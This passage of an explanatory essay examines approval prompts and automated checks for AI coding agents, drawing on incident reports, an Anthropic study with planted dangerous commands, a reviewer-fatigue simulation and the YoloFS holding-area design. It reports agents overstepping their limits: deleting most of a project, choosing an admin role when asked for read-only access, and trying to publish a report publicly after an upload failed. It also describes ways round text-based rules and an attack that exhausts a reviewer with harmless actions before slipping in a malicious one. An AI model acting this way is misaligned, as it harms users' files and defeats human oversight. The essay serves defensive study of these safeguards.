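Users of AI agents now make similar decisions many times a day. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages. Researchers know most about coding agents, which write and test programs on the user's computer, usually with all the user's access.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent gets permission to act. The user describes a task, and the model proposes an action, such as running a command. A program called a harness then runs the action, blocks it or prompts the user for approval. The prompt shows the text of the command, and the user can approve it, refuse it or, in many tools, approve it and all similar commands from then on. The harness runs an approved command and returns the result to the model, which proposes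 the next action. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

An approval prompt is therefore a form of management by consent. The user didn't choose the action and may never have seen a command like it, even though the prompt looks like an "Are you sure?" box.

Harness makers reduce the number of prompts with rules that automatically approve actions they consider low-risk. The rules might allow any command that only lists files but require the user's approval for one that deletes them. VS Code Copilot comes with 122 such rules for commands and OpenCode with 10, while Cursor leaves users to write their own.

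These rules match the text of a command, which is a poor guide to what the command will do. A rule that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, does not stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

A command that an agent asks a person to approve can also do what they expect and something they don't, as with the deleted altitude restrictions. Suppose an agent asks to run `cargo build`, which assembles a program from its parts, and one of those parts is malicious. During the build, that part copies the private key the user needs to log in to other computers. The prompt shows only the build command, which the user did want to run.

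Prompts can also make a simple action hard to understand. In a test by Zhong and colleagues, a user asked the agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex responded with a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the result. It also offered never to ask again about the editing command it was using. A prompt could have shown the one-word change in a single line.

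Some harnesses run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files those commands can reach. This protects whatever is outside the sandbox but also blocks legitimate work, so many harnesses then ask the user for permission to rerun the command without it. After enough of these requests, some users turn the sandbox off.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm. The rest described either demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused damage.

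| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model did the wrong thing, ignored instructions or followed an attacker's | 168 |
| The harness's protections failed or did not suit the task | 218 |
| The user's review failed | 105 |
| – The user had set the agent to run without asking | 80 |
| – The prompt did not tell the user what the command would do | 31 |

The categories overlap, so a single report can count towards several of them. In the 80 automatic approvals, the user had no prompt to misread. According to Zhong and colleagues, users turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. If so, some of the 80 are also failures of prompting.

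The counts don't show how often prompts succeed, because a user who refuses a bad command has little to report and nobody knows how many commands the agents ran without trouble. The reports are more informative about consequences. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved some permanent loss and 31% were easy to repair.

One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had meant to permit one task but had in effect permitted all later deletions. Many "don't ask again" buttons carry the same risk, because they extend a user's approval of one action to future actions that nobody has seen yet.

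People who work with agents describe more careful habits than these reports suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants said they weigh an action's scope and risk, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent and where it is running. They were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access, but set stricter limits on sensitive data, administrator privileges, destructive commands and anything outside the assigned task.

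These are good criteria, but applying them requires information that a prompt often leaves out. A user can't judge the scope of `python3 setup.py` from the command alone. Participants said they understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what happened out of view. They also said that how closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. These are self-reports, which were a poor guide to people's actual checking in the lockout experiments.

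Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. They also want users to be able to reject an entire approach, not just a single action. This matters because an agent can respond to a refusal by trying another command with the same effect. A user who refuses `rm` probably means "don't delete this", but the harness records only that they refused `rm`.

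### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic makes Claude Code, one of the most widely used coding agents. The agent's original default setting was to ask for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, meaning that people become habituated to approval prompts.

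Users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

Users who approve almost all proposed commands may still be reading them. If five in every 1,000 commands were dangerous, users who refused only those five would approve 99.5% of commands without making a mistake. To find out whether users are reading, somebody has to give them a command they should refuse.

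Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode, an automated check that decides whether an action may go ahead, on the same commands. The following breakdown is inferred from the published totals.

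| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Adding the testers as a second check to auto mode would have caught only six more commands, for a total of 943. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure is based on just six refusals, but the difference is what one would expect if some commands are hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous, just as a confusing valve label can mislead two human checkers.

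Fatigue explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. Some testers may have brought habits from their own work. Still, based on these figures, Anthropic could have expected a refusal rate of at most 17% from cutting the number of prompts alone. Fewer prompts would help, but people also need prompts they can understand.

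Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not risking their own work, so they may have been less careful than real users. However, real users have deadlines, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious, so they might also miss more. The true detection rate could well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to make prompts a dependable safeguard.

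The company's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the severity. People also chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

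Users reacted very differently when Claude Code presented a plan and asked whether to carry it out. They rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them. The figure doesn't measure how many dangers people catch, since a user may reject a plan only because they wanted something else. A plan is in ordinary language, comes before the work starts and concerns something the user has an opinion about. In Olson and Sarter's terms, a plan lets the user look for a goal conflict, whereas a command mostly raises questions of implementation, which pilots were worse at judging.

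Approving an agent's plan can't replace checking its actions, because the agent may not follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do.

### Letting software answer the prompt

Anthropic's Claude Code has used auto mode by default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. In this mode, an automated check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

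The check has caught actions that a hurried user could easily have approved. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role that would have given full administrative control over the cloud account. The request could easily have looked correct to someone expecting the agent to create a billing role. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead.

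Automated checks make mistakes too. Auto mode let through 11% of the planted commands in the study with testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples of bad behaviour, and auto mode still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is sound, but the company's own study gives little reason to think an ordinary prompt to approve a command is enough for such a review.

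Careful manual approval may not be a fair baseline for judging automated checks. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, which comes close to approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, an automated check restores protection they had given up.

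### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people tire, a system that asks them about more actions could end up less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. No human reviewers took part. An automated guard gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score, lets the low scores through and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, $C$, and then gets steadily worse. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

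$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but only 60% by the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
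|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through unreviewed, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time a dangerous one arrives. The best number of actions to send is in between, and it rises when the reviewer has more capacity.

Turan says explicitly that this shape follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages are even less informative outside the model, because Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled two-thirds of the actions as ones that need a person's approval or should be blocked, whereas nearly all proposals in ordinary use are harmless.

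A more important difference is that Anthropic's testers began at about 17%, while the simulated reviewer began at 100%, so the testers had much less vigilance to lose. For reviewers like them, asking for approval too often would do less harm than the model predicts, and asking less often would help less.

In the simulation, an attacker could also try to wear the reviewer out by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, a threat pilots rarely have to consider. With a cautious guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack started working at about 100 harmless actions.

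### How far the comparison with pilots goes

Pilots are in most ways better placed than users of AI agents to judge the actions they approve. They train on one type of aircraft and practise in simulators, while many people start using an agent with no training. A pilot can learn what each autoflight mode does, but a coding agent can write commands that nobody has written before. Pilots also handle relatively few clearances in a descent, whereas Anthropic says that developers responding to prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

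The volume of prompts alone makes careful review unlikely. If a user faced 200 prompts in a day and spent 20 seconds on each, reading them would take more than an hour, nearly all of it spent on commands that were fine. Most users would reasonably decide that reading them isn't worth the time, and they would be right about almost every prompt.

The pilots' poor performance is therefore discouraging. They were professionals, they had few proposals to judge, and the conflicts concerned the flying they did for a living. Their training didn't prevent the poor performance, so better training for agent users can't be expected to prevent it either, at least if the prompts still leave out what the machine will do.

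Mitchell and colleagues add that users tend to become less able to judge an agent's work over time. Their position paper reports no new experiment, but it draws on a long line of research on automation. People who delegate work practise it less, so they lose some of the skill they need to judge it, and new users may never acquire that skill. Airlines have this problem too, but they can require pilots to practise, while nobody requires it of people who use an agent to write code.

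Agents have an advantage over aircraft because they can stop while a person decides. A pilot thinking about a clearance is still moving at several hundred miles an hour, while an agent can wait overnight for an answer with little harm beyond the delay, unless it has left something half finished. An agent can also show its work before anything changes, or do the whole job on a copy. A pilot can preview a route as a dashed line, but can't undo it after flying it.

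Most approval prompts stop the agent before each command, when the user can see only what it proposes to run. If the agent first ran the command on a copy of the files, the user could see which ones had changed.

### Approving every action, or approving fewer

The case for approving each action is strongest when the action can't be undone. An agent can't take back a message it has sent or a password it has read out, so any human check has to come first. Frequent approval also keeps the user aware of what the agent is doing. The pilots whose automation loaded clearances for them lost track of the aircraft's state, and a user who sees nothing until the end may lose track of the agent's work in the same way.

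Some experimental evidence supports judging actions as they come up. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review them, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had authorised, than either alternative. But the study gives little support to approval prompts, because people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. In another experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. A preference is weak evidence about safety, though, as the pilots who liked management by consent showed.

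The alternative is to ask people fewer questions and give them more information. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS to do this. The agent works freely, but its changes go into a holding area and leave the real files untouched. After each command, the agent can see what changed and undo it if something looks wrong. At the end, the user sees a list of files that the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted, and only the user can decide whether to keep the changes. This review and decision are like the inspection and transfer steps for updating a plant's safety settings.

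Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS still interrupts the user for that. In the malicious build example, `cargo build` would run without a prompt, but YoloFS would ask the user whether to allow access to their private login key. Someone who only asked to build a program can answer that question without understanding the command that led to it.

In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job, so they stayed in the holding area for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. These results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but much weaker evidence about whether a tired user would spot the three bad changes in a long list. Users could come to approve the final review as automatically as they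 approved the prompts it replaced.

Even so, for work on files, the case for fewer approvals is stronger than the case against them. People in Anthropic's study caught so few dangerous commands that replacing most command prompts with a holding area and an automated check would reduce protection only slightly. Users would also have more attention for the remaining questions, provided those questions name the effect, such as which file the agent wants to read or who will receive the data.

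Work that reaches other people needs more human approval. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but approves each action when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him. A holding area can't recall a comment that the colleague has already read, but the agent can draft the comment so that the engineer sees its exact words and the recipient's name before sending it.
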